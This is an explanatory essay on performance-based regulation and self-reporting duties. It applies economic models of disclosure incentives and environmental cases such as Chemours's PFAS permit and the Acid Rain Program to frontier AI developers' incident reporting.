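# Performance-based regulation and self-reporting for frontier AI developers

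## Kinds of regulation and who checks compliance

Performance-based regulation sets a result that firms must reach, or a harm they must avoid, and leaves the method to them. The textbook example is a limit on car exhaust. The automaker can change the engine, the car's weight or the pollution controls, as long as emissions stay under the limit. Governments also regulate factories, buildings and consumer products this way. Such rules usually rely on self-reporting, in which the firm reports its results to the regulator or the public. US state laws now place reporting duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. It is still unclear whether anyone can also define a safety result for those companies to reach, and whether outsiders could trust the figures they reported. Older industries have a lot of experience relevant to both questions.

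The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) defines a regulation as a binding command from government, as opposed to guidance or a voluntary pledge. If a factory discharges oily wastewater into a river, for example, a regulator who wants a cleaner river can choose from several kinds of command.

A prescriptive standard specifies which actions a factory must take or which equipment it must use, such as fitting a particular type of oil separator and inspecting it every month. A performance standard, sometimes called an outcome-based standard, sets a result the factory must achieve, such as releasing no more than 15 milligrams of oil per litre of wastewater. The factory chooses how to meet that limit, and could either buy the separator or change its process so that less oil reaches the water. Management-based regulation requires the factory to study how oil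 gets into its wastewater, write a plan to control it and follow the plan. A disclosure duty requires the factory to publish how much oil it discharged last year, but does not by itself limit the amount.

A rule's name can be misleading about what kind of regulation it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls its national limits on industrial wastewater "technology-based", which sounds prescriptive. But as EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* explains, the agency identifies the best technology that an industry can afford and sets a numeric limit based on how well that technology performs. Factories must meet the limit but don't have to install the technology, so this is a performance standard. Where numeric limits are infeasible, a permit can instead require "best management practices", which, despite their name, are mostly prescriptive measures such as maintenance procedures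 or a schedule of activities.

Massachusetts has had something closer to a true management-based rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a state law under which firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals had to trace those chemicals through the plant and write a plan to use less of them. A state-authorised planner certified each plan, but the firm did not have to follow it and the public could not read it.

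### Means or ends, micro or macro

The National Academies' committee classified rules by whether they command a means (an action) or an end (a result). It also distinguished rules that target one link in the chain of causes leading to the harm, which it called "micro", from rules that target the harm itself, which it called "macro". The grid below applies both distinctions to the factory.

| | Means | Ends |
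|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install this separator. Usual label: prescriptive. | Discharge no more than 15 mg of oil per litre. Usual label: performance-based. |
| **Macro** | Analyse how the plant could pollute the river, write a plan, follow it. Usual label: management-based. | Do not pollute the river, and pay for the damage if you do. Usual label: general duty or liability. |

The grid adapts earlier work by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who sat on the committee. A tax on each kilogram of oil discharged, or a market in permits to discharge it, belongs in the micro-ends cell because the regulator still looks at what comes out of the pipe, though the amount may differ between factories. The National Academies treat a disclosure duty as micro-means if its purpose is to inform the people who live along the river. A duty meant to make the factory's managers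 notice their own pollution and act on it is macro-means, since gathering the facts is the first step of any plan, and Coglianese and Lazer call it an elementary form of management-based regulation.

The labels in everyday use are much looser. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, warned pipeline regulators that people use "performance-based" both for rules that specify outcomes and for rules that require management plans. The confusion matters in practice. A company that says it welcomes performance-based regulation may be welcoming a limit that someone can measure, or it may be welcoming a duty to write a document. (Management-based rules are also prescriptive in one plain sense, since they tell firms how to manage themselves.)

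### The final harm or a proxy for it

A performance standard can fall in either of the two "ends" cells, and the choice affects how well compliance prevents harm. A limit on oil discharged from a pipe, for example, is a proxy for the harms people care about, such as dead fish and bad drinking water. EPA develops its national discharge limits without regard to the effect on any particular river, which separate water quality standards address. Three factories on the same bank could therefore all meet their limits while the river below them stays polluted.

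A regulator could also set a standard for the river itself, and EPA has tried this. According to Bricker Graydon's *Supreme Court Limits EPA Permitting Authority*, a law firm's summary, the agency routinely put "end-result" terms into discharge permits, which named the result and left the permit holder to work out how to achieve it. In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Clean Water Act gives EPA no authority to make a discharger responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into (SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). The ruling is about one statute, and Congress could write a different one. But under any statute, a factory with a clean discharge could break such a rule because of a plant upstream, so a standard on the final harm needs some way to determine who caused it.

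Performance-based regulation also requires that the regulator can observe harm in time to act. A regulator may be able to wait for measurements of pollution in a river, but it can't wait for a nuclear meltdown, so there it has to judge predicted performance, usually from a computer model. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports on a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model and data in a way that makes its approach look safe, when a disinterested reader would find problems. Liability after an accident is a weak substitute, because firms may assume that the accident won't happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what they would pay if it did.

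Proxies closer to the firm's daily work avoid some of this. The same workshop discussed counting how often a nuclear plant shuts down. A shutdown isn't dangerous in itself, but frequent shutdowns suggest that the plant has problems, and the regulator can step in early. However, a firm can satisfy a proxy and still miss the goal. US regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but the bottles were also hard for adults to open, and frustrated adults left them open, which raised the risk of child poisoning. Coglianese gives this example in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) and calls the problem tunnel vision.

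Performance standards also vary in how specific they are. A railway rule might require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard, or that they stay at least three feet away from it. The first version is closer to the real concern, but it leaves room for the railway and the inspector to disagree about what counts as a hazard. The second is easier to check because the inspector only has to measure a distance.

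### Who measures, and who checks

What a rule demands, who measures whether the firm has complied, and who checks that measurement are three separate questions. A performance standard need not mean that the firm grades itself, and a prescriptive rule need not mean that an inspector visits, though people often assume both.

A government inspector could check the factory's 15-milligram limit by filling a bottle at the pipe every week and sending it to a government laboratory. The rule's design allows this, though the cost might prevent it. Something similar happens in American meat plants. The Department of Agriculture requires each plant to write a food-safety plan, which is management-based regulation, but the law also regulates results by prohibiting plants from shipping contaminated or spoiled meat. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the department's inspectors can read a plant's records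 and can also collect samples and take their own measurements.

A prescriptive rule can also rely on self-reporting, as it does for dental offices. Many fillings contain mercury, and scraps of them go down the drain. EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Dental Category* requires dental offices to catch the scraps with a device called an amalgam separator and to follow two practices that the American Dental Association recommends. The rule is mostly prescriptive, but it includes a small performance standard: OC San, the sanitation district of Orange County, California, notes that an equivalent device is acceptable if it removes 95 percent of the solids on average. Dental offices in San Diego report their own compliance by filing a single report, according to the City of San Diego's *Dental Amalgam* page.

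A factory self-monitors when it samples its own discharge, and self-reports when it sends the results to the regulator or discloses a spill. Verification means that someone other than the firm checks whether the report is true. An audit is the most demanding kind of verification, in which an independent body gets access to non-public information and states a conclusion. Private parties can also verify compliance. EPA, for example, has experimented with using private auditors, including insurers' engineers, to check whether chemical plants follow its accident-prevention rules.

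The usefulness of a measurement also depends on the test method and the burden of proof. EPA can enforce a numeric limit only if an approved test procedure exists for the pollutant. Otherwise, the factory and the agency could get different results, each correct under its own method. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) lists the burden of proof among the ways in which performance standards differ. The regulator may have to show that the factory exceeded the limit, or the factory may have to show that it did not. If the burden is on the regulator, missing data helps the factory.

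### The case for performance standards, and its condition

The usual argument for performance standards is that they lower costs and encourage innovation. A firm knows its own plant better than any regulator can, so it will tend to find the cheapest way to meet the limit. If someone invents a better separator next year, the firm can buy it without waiting for a new rule. A prescriptive standard requires the same equipment even at plants where it is expensive or works badly, and gives nobody a reason to look for anything better. The Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations all endorsed this reasoning (Coglianese, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2015).

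A performance standard loses its advantage over a prescriptive one if there is only one way to meet it. If only one device on the market can get oil below 15 milligrams, a standard set at that level in effect requires firms to use that device. Small firms may prefer instructions anyway, because working out how to comply costs money. Several participants in a workshop reported by Coglianese and colleagues thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations, but acknowledged that hardly any empirical studies supported this view. Fifteen years later, Coglianese still found the case for performance standards largely theoretical.

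Coglianese's own, more specific objection is that the argument assumes firms achieve results close to those the rule mandates. If they don't, a firm may save money by giving the public less of the benefit the rule was meant to provide. After Volkswagen's diesel cars turned out to pollute far more than the legal limits allowed, he wrote that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". The freedom to choose a cheaper method also lets a firm find ways to pass the test without delivering the result, sometimes by fraud and sometimes legally. Coglianese grants that firms can game any kind of rule, but he thinks performance standards make this more likely because they fix attention on a narrow target and leave everything else open. This seems right, and it means that performance-based regulation depends mostly on measuring results well. One workshop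 participant suggested that a government that properly monitored every firm's results might find itself "essentially running everything again".

Coglianese and Lazer offer a rough guide for choosing between kinds of rules. A performance standard is viable where government can cheaply measure the result or something that tracks it closely. For example, a regulator can calculate a power plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector in the chimney. A prescriptive standard can work where firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one good answer will suit nearly all of them. Management-based regulation is for cases where results are difficult to measure and firms differ. The regulator still has to check compliance, and now needs staff who can tell a serious plan from a superficial one, because firms have little reason to carry out an expensive plan if nobody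 can tell the difference.

### Frontier developers and what regulators can see

A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and they call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model acquires its abilities during training. The developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, and runs an enormous amount of data through it while software repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce a "loss", a score of how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Nobody writes the abilities in by hand, so developers find out what they have made by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model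 can do or tends to do. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether the developer sells access to the public or uses it inside the company.

Regulators know less than the firms at each of these stages. The developer holds the model, the training data, the records of the training run and the evaluation results, while an outsider sees at most the finished product. An inspector can sample the water downstream of a factory without the owner's permission, but can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives access. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) adds that AI models differ greatly from one another, change quickly and serve more purposes than a regulator could list in advance, and concludes that management-based rules suit AI better than fixed limits. Developers may not know what their own models can do either, because changes in training configuration or data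 preparation can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and a developer may not have run the evaluation that would show the effect. A duty to report what the firm already knows doesn't fill that gap unless the law also requires the firm to run the evaluation.

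## Why a firm would report its own violations

Firms often tell regulators about their own spills and safety violations, including some that the regulator would never have found. Economists usually explain this by saying that firms expect worse treatment if they stay silent. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) used this explanation to model when a violator will come forward and how much its report saves the regulator.

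### The reporting condition

Each firm in the model chooses whether to commit an act that does harm h to other people. The act brings the firm a benefit b, such as the money it saves by not treating its waste, and b differs from firm to firm. The regulator examines each firm with probability p, at a cost of c per examination, and an examination always reveals whether the firm committed the act. A violator that the regulator catches pays a fine s, which can't exceed some maximum, such as everything the firm owns.

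If firms can't report themselves, a violator pays a fine s with probability p, so its expected fine is ps. A firm violates if its benefit from doing so is at least ps. A share F(ps) of firms have a smaller benefit and comply, and the remaining 1 − F(ps) violate. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart in advance, so it examines both at the same rate, p. If each examination costs c, the regulator spends pc per firm on average.

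Now suppose the regulator offers a reduced fine r to any firm that reports its own violation, and does not examine firms that report. A violator can pay r for certain or stay silent and pay ps on average. It reports if r ≤ ps.

If the penalty for a reported violation, r, is higher than the expected penalty for an unreported one, ps (the probability of examination, p, times the penalty if caught, s), nobody reports. If r is lower than ps, violators expect to pay less than before, and some firms that used to comply will stop. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set r equal to ps and assume that a firm with nothing to gain either way reports truthfully. Every firm then makes the same choice about the harmful act as before, but all the violators report. The regulator examines only firms that report nothing. If each examination costs c and a share F(ps) of firms comply, its average cost per firm falls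 from pc to pcF(ps), a saving of [1 − F(ps)]pc.

For example, a regulator might oversee 1,000 firms, 300 of which violate the rules, and examine each firm with probability p = 0.2 at a cost of c = $50,000 per examination. Without self-reporting, it carries out 200 examinations for $10 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million, a violator's expected fine is $200,000, and the regulator lets any firm that reports itself pay that amount instead. All 300 violators accept. The regulator then examines a fifth of the other 700 firms, which is 140 examinations for $7 million. Its income from fines is still $60 million on average, because 300 firms each pay $200,000 instead of about 60 paying $1 million each.

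There are still 300 violations, though. Self-reporting at this price saves money but deters no additional firms unless the regulator spends the $3 million on more examinations.

The 140 remaining examinations will all find nothing, since every violator has already reported. The regulator must still carry them out so that each firm that reports nothing faces a real chance of examination. If it cancelled them, p would be zero, silence would cost nothing, and no firm would pay $200,000 to confess. Self-reporting makes verification cheaper but still depends on it. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) compares the regulator's position to that of a peacetime army, which costs money even when it never fights.

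With a higher maximum fine, the regulator can examine fewer firms and keep the expected fine the same, an argument that Kaplow and Shavell take from the economist Gary Becker. If the maximum were $2 million, the regulator could halve p to 0.1, keep the expected fine at $200,000 and spend $3.5 million on examinations. With a maximum of $250,000, it would have to examine 80 percent of the silent firms to keep the same expected fine, at a cost of $28 million.

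### Errors, paperwork and other frictions

The result holds under several changes to the model. If harm is a matter of chance, as when a factory takes precautions and has a spill anyway, firms report the harm when it occurs, and the condition is still r ≤ ps. Self-reporting is more attractive when firms dislike risk, because they would pay somewhat more than $200,000 to escape a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million.

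Self-reporting saves the regulator more when examinations miss violations. If half of all examinations of violators miss the violation, the expected fine for silence in the example falls to $100,000, and the regulator has to examine twice as often to bring it back to $200,000. Its total costs rise, but each report now spares it twice as much work, so the saving from self-reporting grows from $3 million to $6 million. False findings of violations are more troubling. If examinations sometimes find violations that never happened, only innocent firms pay the full fine, because all the guilty firms have reported.

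Reports also cost money to process. If collecting a payment costs the regulator d, the saving per violator falls from pc to pc − (1 − p)d, because the regulator now collects from firms it would never have examined. In the example, self-reporting saves money only if d is below $12,500. A report on an AI model's behaviour takes specialists to interpret, so processing it could easily cost more than that, though so would examining the model.

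How much enforcement effort a self-report saves also depends on the method of enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish examination, where the regulator doesn't know whether anything happened, from investigation, where it knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit. A confession can end an investigation, but a driver who confesses to speeding on a road that police are watching saves them almost no work, because they have to stay for everyone else. An AI incident inside a developer's own systems looks most like the examination case, since outsiders may not know there is anything to look for.

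Working independently, Malik also concluded in 1993 that self-reporting can save monitoring costs, according to *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*, a chapter on pollution permits. In practice, though, not every violator reports. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, or that violators may underestimate their chance of getting caught or know that it is low in their particular case. Some firms also don't report because they don't know they have committed a violation.

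### Firms that would rather not know

The last problem is more serious than it looks. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in the working paper that preceded their article, considered raising the expected penalty for a false report so that ignorant firms would pay to learn the truth. They doubted that this was always worthwhile. In the example, a report saves the regulator $10,000 in expected examination costs. If that saving were the only benefit, pushing a firm into a $30,000 self-audit would waste money.

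Firms usually have more than one reason to look for their own violations, because a firm that finds a problem can fix it. Pfaff and Sanchirico's paper is about why firms don't look. In one of its cases, the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, paid for an environmental review and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the problem, which the state would never have found, and the state used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

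An internal review leaves behind documents and employees who know about the problem, and either can lead the regulator to it. Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example in which the regulator catches 30 percent of violators that have investigated themselves and 15 percent of those that haven't. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak does $1 million of harm. The fine has to be about $3.3 million to make the expected fine equal the harm for a firm that has investigated itself. A firm that hasn't then expects to pay only $500,000.

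If the repair costs $600,000, society is better off if the firm finds and fixes the leak, since that prevents $1 million of harm. But the firm does better by not looking, even if looking is free. If the repair costs $2 million, the firm wouldn't make it in any case, and looking doubles its expected fine.

In principle, the regulator could solve this by charging more when a firm hasn't looked, about $6.7 million here, so that the expected fine is $1 million either way. But regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using clues, one of which is how the violation came to light. In their example, 70 percent of the self-investigating firms that the regulator catches are caught with a revealing document, against 20 percent of the others. A low fine for violations found through documents and a very high one for the rest would then reward firms for having looked.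 (Their text gives the two fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm. The sums only balance if the lower fine is one and one-third times the harm.)

Another of their proposals, inverse negligence, adds a penalty for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. The firm is punished for not knowing, whereas criminal law usually punishes knowledge. The regulator has to know roughly what the repair would have cost, but not how the firm decided whether to investigate.

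A regulator could also reduce penalties for violations that firms disclose, but a firm might then report small violations to draw attention away from large ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations firms disclosed under EPA's leniency policy were typically minor. This is consistent with that concern, but it could also mean that most violations are minor.

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide which evaluations to run. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If a test finds a dangerous capability, the developer has something to report, and some of its employees know about it. Inverse negligence seems the most useful of Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideas here. A regulator could penalise a developer more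 heavily for an incident that an affordable evaluation would have revealed, although it would first have to establish which evaluations those were.

### How lenient to be

The EPA adopted a leniency policy in 1995. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, a firm could avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. A firm that found the violation some other way got a 75 percent reduction. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm. Many companies wanted more leniency, and 21 states passed laws that kept audit documents out of court. Some of those laws also granted immunity from penalties.

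The model suggests a limit to such generosity, because any r below ps lowers the penalty a firm can expect for committing the violation. Evidence from the states is consistent with this. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited protections tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

Lower fines can still increase compliance. *Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) shows this for a regulator that can enforce compliance as well as collect fines. A lower fine for admitted violations persuades more firms to admit them, and the regulator can then make those firms stop. The timing of leniency also matters. In the optimal scheme in *Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon, 2022), amnesty can grow more generous up to a limit and then reset. People with little to gain from crime report throughout, while those with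 the most to gain wait for the end of each cycle.

All these models treat the violator as one decision-maker, but a company's managers and board may want different things. In *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Masaki Iwasaki models a manager who decides whether to commit a crime and a board that decides whether to investigate. A fine on the company lowers the value of the manager's shares. Prosecutors may also punish her directly, but they often can't prove a case against a senior executive.

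Suppose that if the crime is discovered, the manager would lose $500,000 in personal penalties, plus $2 million on her shares if the company pays the full fine. The authorities find 20 percent of such crimes on their own, and an investigation by the board would raise that to 80 percent. With no leniency, the board doesn't investigate, and the manager's expected loss is $500,000. If reporting reduces the company's fine by 80 percent, the board has enough reason to investigate, and her expected loss rises to $720,000. If the authorities waive the company's fine entirely, the board still investigates, but she loses nothing on her shares, and her expected loss drops to $400,000. So as leniency increases, crime first falls and then rises.

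In *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, Angelucci and Han (2015) also recommend against full amnesty for the company. In their model, an employee commits the harmful act and the employer can write a contract that discourages it. They would reduce the employer's penalty only partly when an employee confesses, so that the employer still has a reason to prevent misconduct. An employee who confesses should get full amnesty if he is indifferent to risk, while one whose employer turns him in should get none. Existing schemes often shield employees when the company reports, which gives them much less reason to come forward first.

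### An AI developer's choice

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator who reports loses only r, the sanction for a reported violation. A developer that reports a critical safety incident may also lose customers and investors. If k is that loss and L is the corresponding loss when the incident is discovered without a report, the developer reports if r + k ≤ p(s + L), where p is the probability of discovery and s is the sanction for an unreported violation.

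Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in reputation. The law imposes no fine for the incident itself, so r is zero, and the maximum fine for silence is $1 million, roughly the scale of the caps in US state laws. The regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out and would keep what it found confidential, so L is also zero. Silence would cost $200,000 on average, one-hundredth of the cost of reporting. Even if detection were certain, silence would cost only $1 million. The penalty therefore gives the developer no financial reason to report, though it might do so anyway because it takes the law seriously.

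The table changes one or two of these illustrative numbers at a time.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | 0.2 × $1m = $0.2m | No |
| Whistleblowers raise detection to 60% | $20m | 0.6 × $1m = $0.6m | No |
| Public exposure of a cover-up costs $60m | $20m | 0.2 × $61m = $12.2m | No |
| Both of the above | $20m | 0.6 × $61m = $36.6m | Yes |
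| $1m fine for each of 100 days of silence | $20m | 0.2 × $100m = $20m | Just |
| Protection from lawsuits only | $20m | $0.2m | No |
| Regulator keeps the report confidential | $0.1m | $0.2m | Yes |
| Developer forfeits a $100m deposit | $20m | 0.2 × $101m = $20.2m | Yes |

Whistleblowers make a difference here only if exposure is expensive. If an exposed cover-up would cost the developer $60 million in reputation, it reports once the chance of exposure reaches about one in three. But protecting whistleblowers also gives developers more reason not to test their models thoroughly. Employees can only reveal what the company has discovered, so protection raises the risk of exposure most for the developers that test the most thoroughly.

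Larger penalties are the most direct change. Kaplow and Shavell's model caps fines at the violator's wealth, but a large frontier developer could pay far more than $1 million, so the effective limit is the one set by statute. A fine that accumulates daily can reach $100 million without an extreme penalty for any single day. Personal penalties for executives are another option. US law already allows fines or imprisonment for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, separately from any penalty for the release.

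Protection from lawsuits doesn't prevent a loss of reputation, and it helps only if reporting would also expose the developer to claims for damages. Confidentiality helps much more, but it keeps the public uninformed. Kolt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the government knows which company reported an incident, while other developers and outside experts receive an anonymous version. They admit that readers might guess the company from the evaluations it ran.

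The same paper proposes the refundable deposit, which developers would pay before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose researcher Asher Brass was one of the ten authors, repeats the proposal in its summary, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The proposal is one sentence long and gives no amount. The $100 million in the table is about the amount needed to offset a $20 million loss at a 20 percent chance of detection.

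Unlike a fine, a deposit is already held by the scheme, so no statute is needed to collect it. But someone still has to detect the failure to report, and the scheme has to attract developers who could keep their money by staying out. Kolt and colleagues would have developers commit together, so that none has to worry about exposing itself while its rivals stay silent, and would share safety information only with those who contribute. It is doubtful that these benefits justify tying up $100 million. Rewards would not require developers to tie up money. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes research by Peng Sun of Duke University that favours paying firms to disclose violations, on a scale that declines between inspections. But outweighing a $20 million loss would mean paying a developer nearly that much for admitting to its own incident.

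Returning the deposit in instalments also weakens its effect over time. Once the developer in the table has half its money back, staying silent costs it only $10.2 million on average, and it stops reporting. To prevent that, developers would have to keep topping up the deposit, or the scheme would have to hold all of it for as long as they trained frontier models.

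## How firms measure and report their own pollution

Most environmental reporting is routine. A factory sends its regulator pollution measurements every month, whether or not anything went wrong, and the regulator finds violations by comparing the measurements with a limit. The factory usually takes the samples itself. Economic models of reporting instead treat a report as an admission of a violation, which a firm can make or withhold.

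### One permit on the Ohio River

Chemours, a chemical company that DuPont spun off in 2015, makes fluoropolymers (the family of plastics that includes Teflon) at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The process uses HFPO-DA, one of the PFAS, which are called "forever chemicals" because they persist in the environment for a very long time. In 2018 the state issued a permit with performance standards that limit how much HFPO-DA the plant can release from several of its outlets.

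These limits are proxies for a health goal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the state started from a goal of 140 parts per trillion in drinking water, or 0.14 micrograms per litre. Since January 2022, the monthly average at outlet 006 has had to stay at or below 0.14 micrograms per litre. At outlet 002 the limit is 1.4 micrograms per litre, ten times the health goal, with a maximum of 2.3 on any day.

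Chemours samples the water and enters the monthly average and the highest daily value in a discharge monitoring report, which it sends to the state. Permits set the deadlines for these reports. A permit that EPA (2020) issued to a Navy logistics centre in Washington State requires the report by the 20th of the following month, and a phone call within 24 hours of discovering certain violations. A responsible official must also certify, under penalty of law, that the report is accurate. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) notes that employees who deliberately misreport can go to jail, while the company pays the fine for excess pollution. Employees therefore have a strong reason to report truthfully even if the company would profit from a lie.

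EPA's compliance order of April 2023, reproduced in ToxicDocs' *Index of Enclosed Documents*, lists 69 figures from Chemours's own reports that exceeded the limits for HFPO-DA and PFOA, the chemical HFPO-DA replaced. Of these, 56 date from after the stricter limits took effect. The worst of the 69, in September 2022, was 74 micrograms of HFPO-DA per litre at outlet 002, or 32 times the daily limit.

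A monthly average can rest on very little data. In all 11 months that the order lists for outlet 006, the average equals the highest daily value, so Chemours probably took one sample a month there. The order also gives the same average and maximum for HFPO-DA and PFOA at outlet 002 in July 2022. Two chemicals are unlikely to match on both, so someone at Chemours or EPA probably copied numbers into the wrong row.

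Inspectors look for things that can't be seen in the monthly numbers. During a three-day visit to the plant in November 2018, an EPA team found stained ground, torn liners in waste bins and a partly uncovered drain next to waste containing HFPO-DA. Rainwater from the yard where Chemours stored the bins ran untreated to outlet 011, which had the highest HFPO-DA readings of any outlet in the company's reports. But the permit set no numeric limit for HFPO-DA there and required only quarterly sampling.

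Inspections are a weaker check on the samples themselves. According to Shimshack and Ward, most inspections of paper mills in the 1990s covered equipment and records, and only the longest kinds, which took about 30 days, included independent sampling. Inspectors had to discuss their plan with the mill's managers beforehand, and the law prohibited purely random inspections.

An accurate report can also omit important information. A monthly discharge report, for example, covers only the pollutants that the permit names. DuPont, which ran Washington Works before Chemours, agreed in 2005 to pay $10.25 million to settle a case in which EPA alleged that it had withheld information about PFOA, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

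### From reported violation to fine

Chemours first reported a figure above its limits in the month its permit took effect. More than four years later, EPA ordered more sampling and a treatment plan but did not impose a fine. In December 2024 a local group, the West Virginia Rivers Coalition, used a provision of the Clean Water Act that lets citizens enforce a permit when the government doesn't. It alleged 199 violations and asked for penalties of up to $66,712 a day for each.

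Before the hearing, both sides agreed on the HFPO-DA concentrations that Chemours had reported, so nobody had to prove what Chemours had discharged. There was also outside evidence, which Chemours could not have hidden by leaving a number out of its report. Chemical Processing's *Judge Orders Chemours to Stop Exceeding PFAS Limits* describes a court filing about November 2024, when the monthly averages at two outlets were 454 and 166 percent over the limit. According to the filing, the spike was noticeable at Cincinnati's drinking water intake, 270 river miles downstream.

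In August 2025 the judge ordered Chemours to comply, although the company had estimated compliance would take 27 months. Chemours appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Chemours Says West Virginia Plant Doesn’t Endanger Water Supply* (2025) reports the company's argument that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, because the resident whose case they relied on didn't drink the affected water.

The federal penalty came in June 2026, nearly eight years after the first reported exceedance. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450 million* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $22.5 million. The rest of the total goes to treatment systems, clean drinking water and other remedies. The penalty covers alleged violations at several plants and under several laws, not just the 69 figures in EPA's order. EPA based it on what Chemours could afford, according to the National Law Review's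 *EPA Announces $450 Million Settlement with PFAS Manufacturer* (2026). Chemours (2026) expected to pay in three annual instalments once a court approved the deal. It also settled with the Rivers Coalition for less than $1 million.

Ordinary fines are far smaller. The Washington Department of Ecology fined a paper mill $27,000 for a spill and 14 discharges above its permit limits, or about $1,800 per violation (*PTPC fined for water quality violations*). The mill attributed the violations to leaking pipes, equipment failures and freezing weather. The state penalised it twice in 2023 and again in 2025, when it fined the mill $20,000 after leaking pipes caused two more spills (*Port Townsend Paper fined $20,000 for water quality violations*, 2025). Fines of this size probably wouldn't cover the cost of replacing much pipe.

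### How the Acid Rain Program treats a broken meter

The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants, requires a figure for every hour of operation. Each ton that a plant reports costs it one allowance, which it could otherwise sell to another plant. The plant can fit a scrubber, burn coal with less sulphur or buy more allowances. One instrument in the chimney measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide and another measures the flow of gas. The plant then calculates its emissions:

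pounds per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration (parts per million) × gas flow (cubic feet per hour)

At 500 parts per million and 60 million cubic feet an hour, the plant emits 4,980 pounds, or about 2.5 tons, and owes about 2.5 allowances for that hour.

Because a low reading saves money, EPA regulates the instruments closely. Every day, the plant feeds gas of known concentration into the analyser and checks the reading. Every quarter, it repeats the check at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, a test team measures emissions in the same chimney with separate equipment. If the plant's monitor reads systematically lower than the team's, the plant has to adjust its later readings upwards, but it can't adjust them downwards if the monitor reads high. (The plant hires the test team, an arrangement that can bias results, as an experiment with auditors in Gujarat, India, found.)

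If a monitor breaks or fails a test, the plant must fill in the missing hourly data under a fixed rule. For sulphur dioxide concentration, the rule's main steps depend on the share of hours with valid data over roughly the past year of operation.

| Hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value the plant must use |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
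| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit |

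Suppose a plant with a good record emits 2.5 tons in a typical hour and 3.2 tons at the 90th percentile, and its monitor fails for 100 hours. If missing hours counted as zero, the plant would save 250 allowances and have little reason to hurry the repair. If they counted as the plant's average, it would neither gain nor lose on a typical day, but it could gain by letting the monitor fail whenever it planned to burn dirtier coal. Under the 90th-percentile rule, with gas flow held constant, the plant gives up 320 allowances, 70 more than with a working monitor.

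For each hour missing from its monitoring data, a plant gains the difference between its true emissions and the substitute value, so it benefits only if it emits more than that value. The obvious case is a failed scrubber, so a plant with a scrubber must show that it was working properly during the gap or use the maximum potential value. Frequent gaps also lead to higher substitute values. Short gaps at a well-run plant make little difference either way, which leaves a little room for abuse.

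Missing data usually costs a plant's owner money, and EPA doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the monitor on purpose. Honest and dishonest owners therefore both want the monitor repaired. An owner whose plant ends the year without enough allowances pays an automatic penalty for each excess ton and must also make up the shortfall. The penalty was originally $2,000 per ton and has since been raised with inflation.

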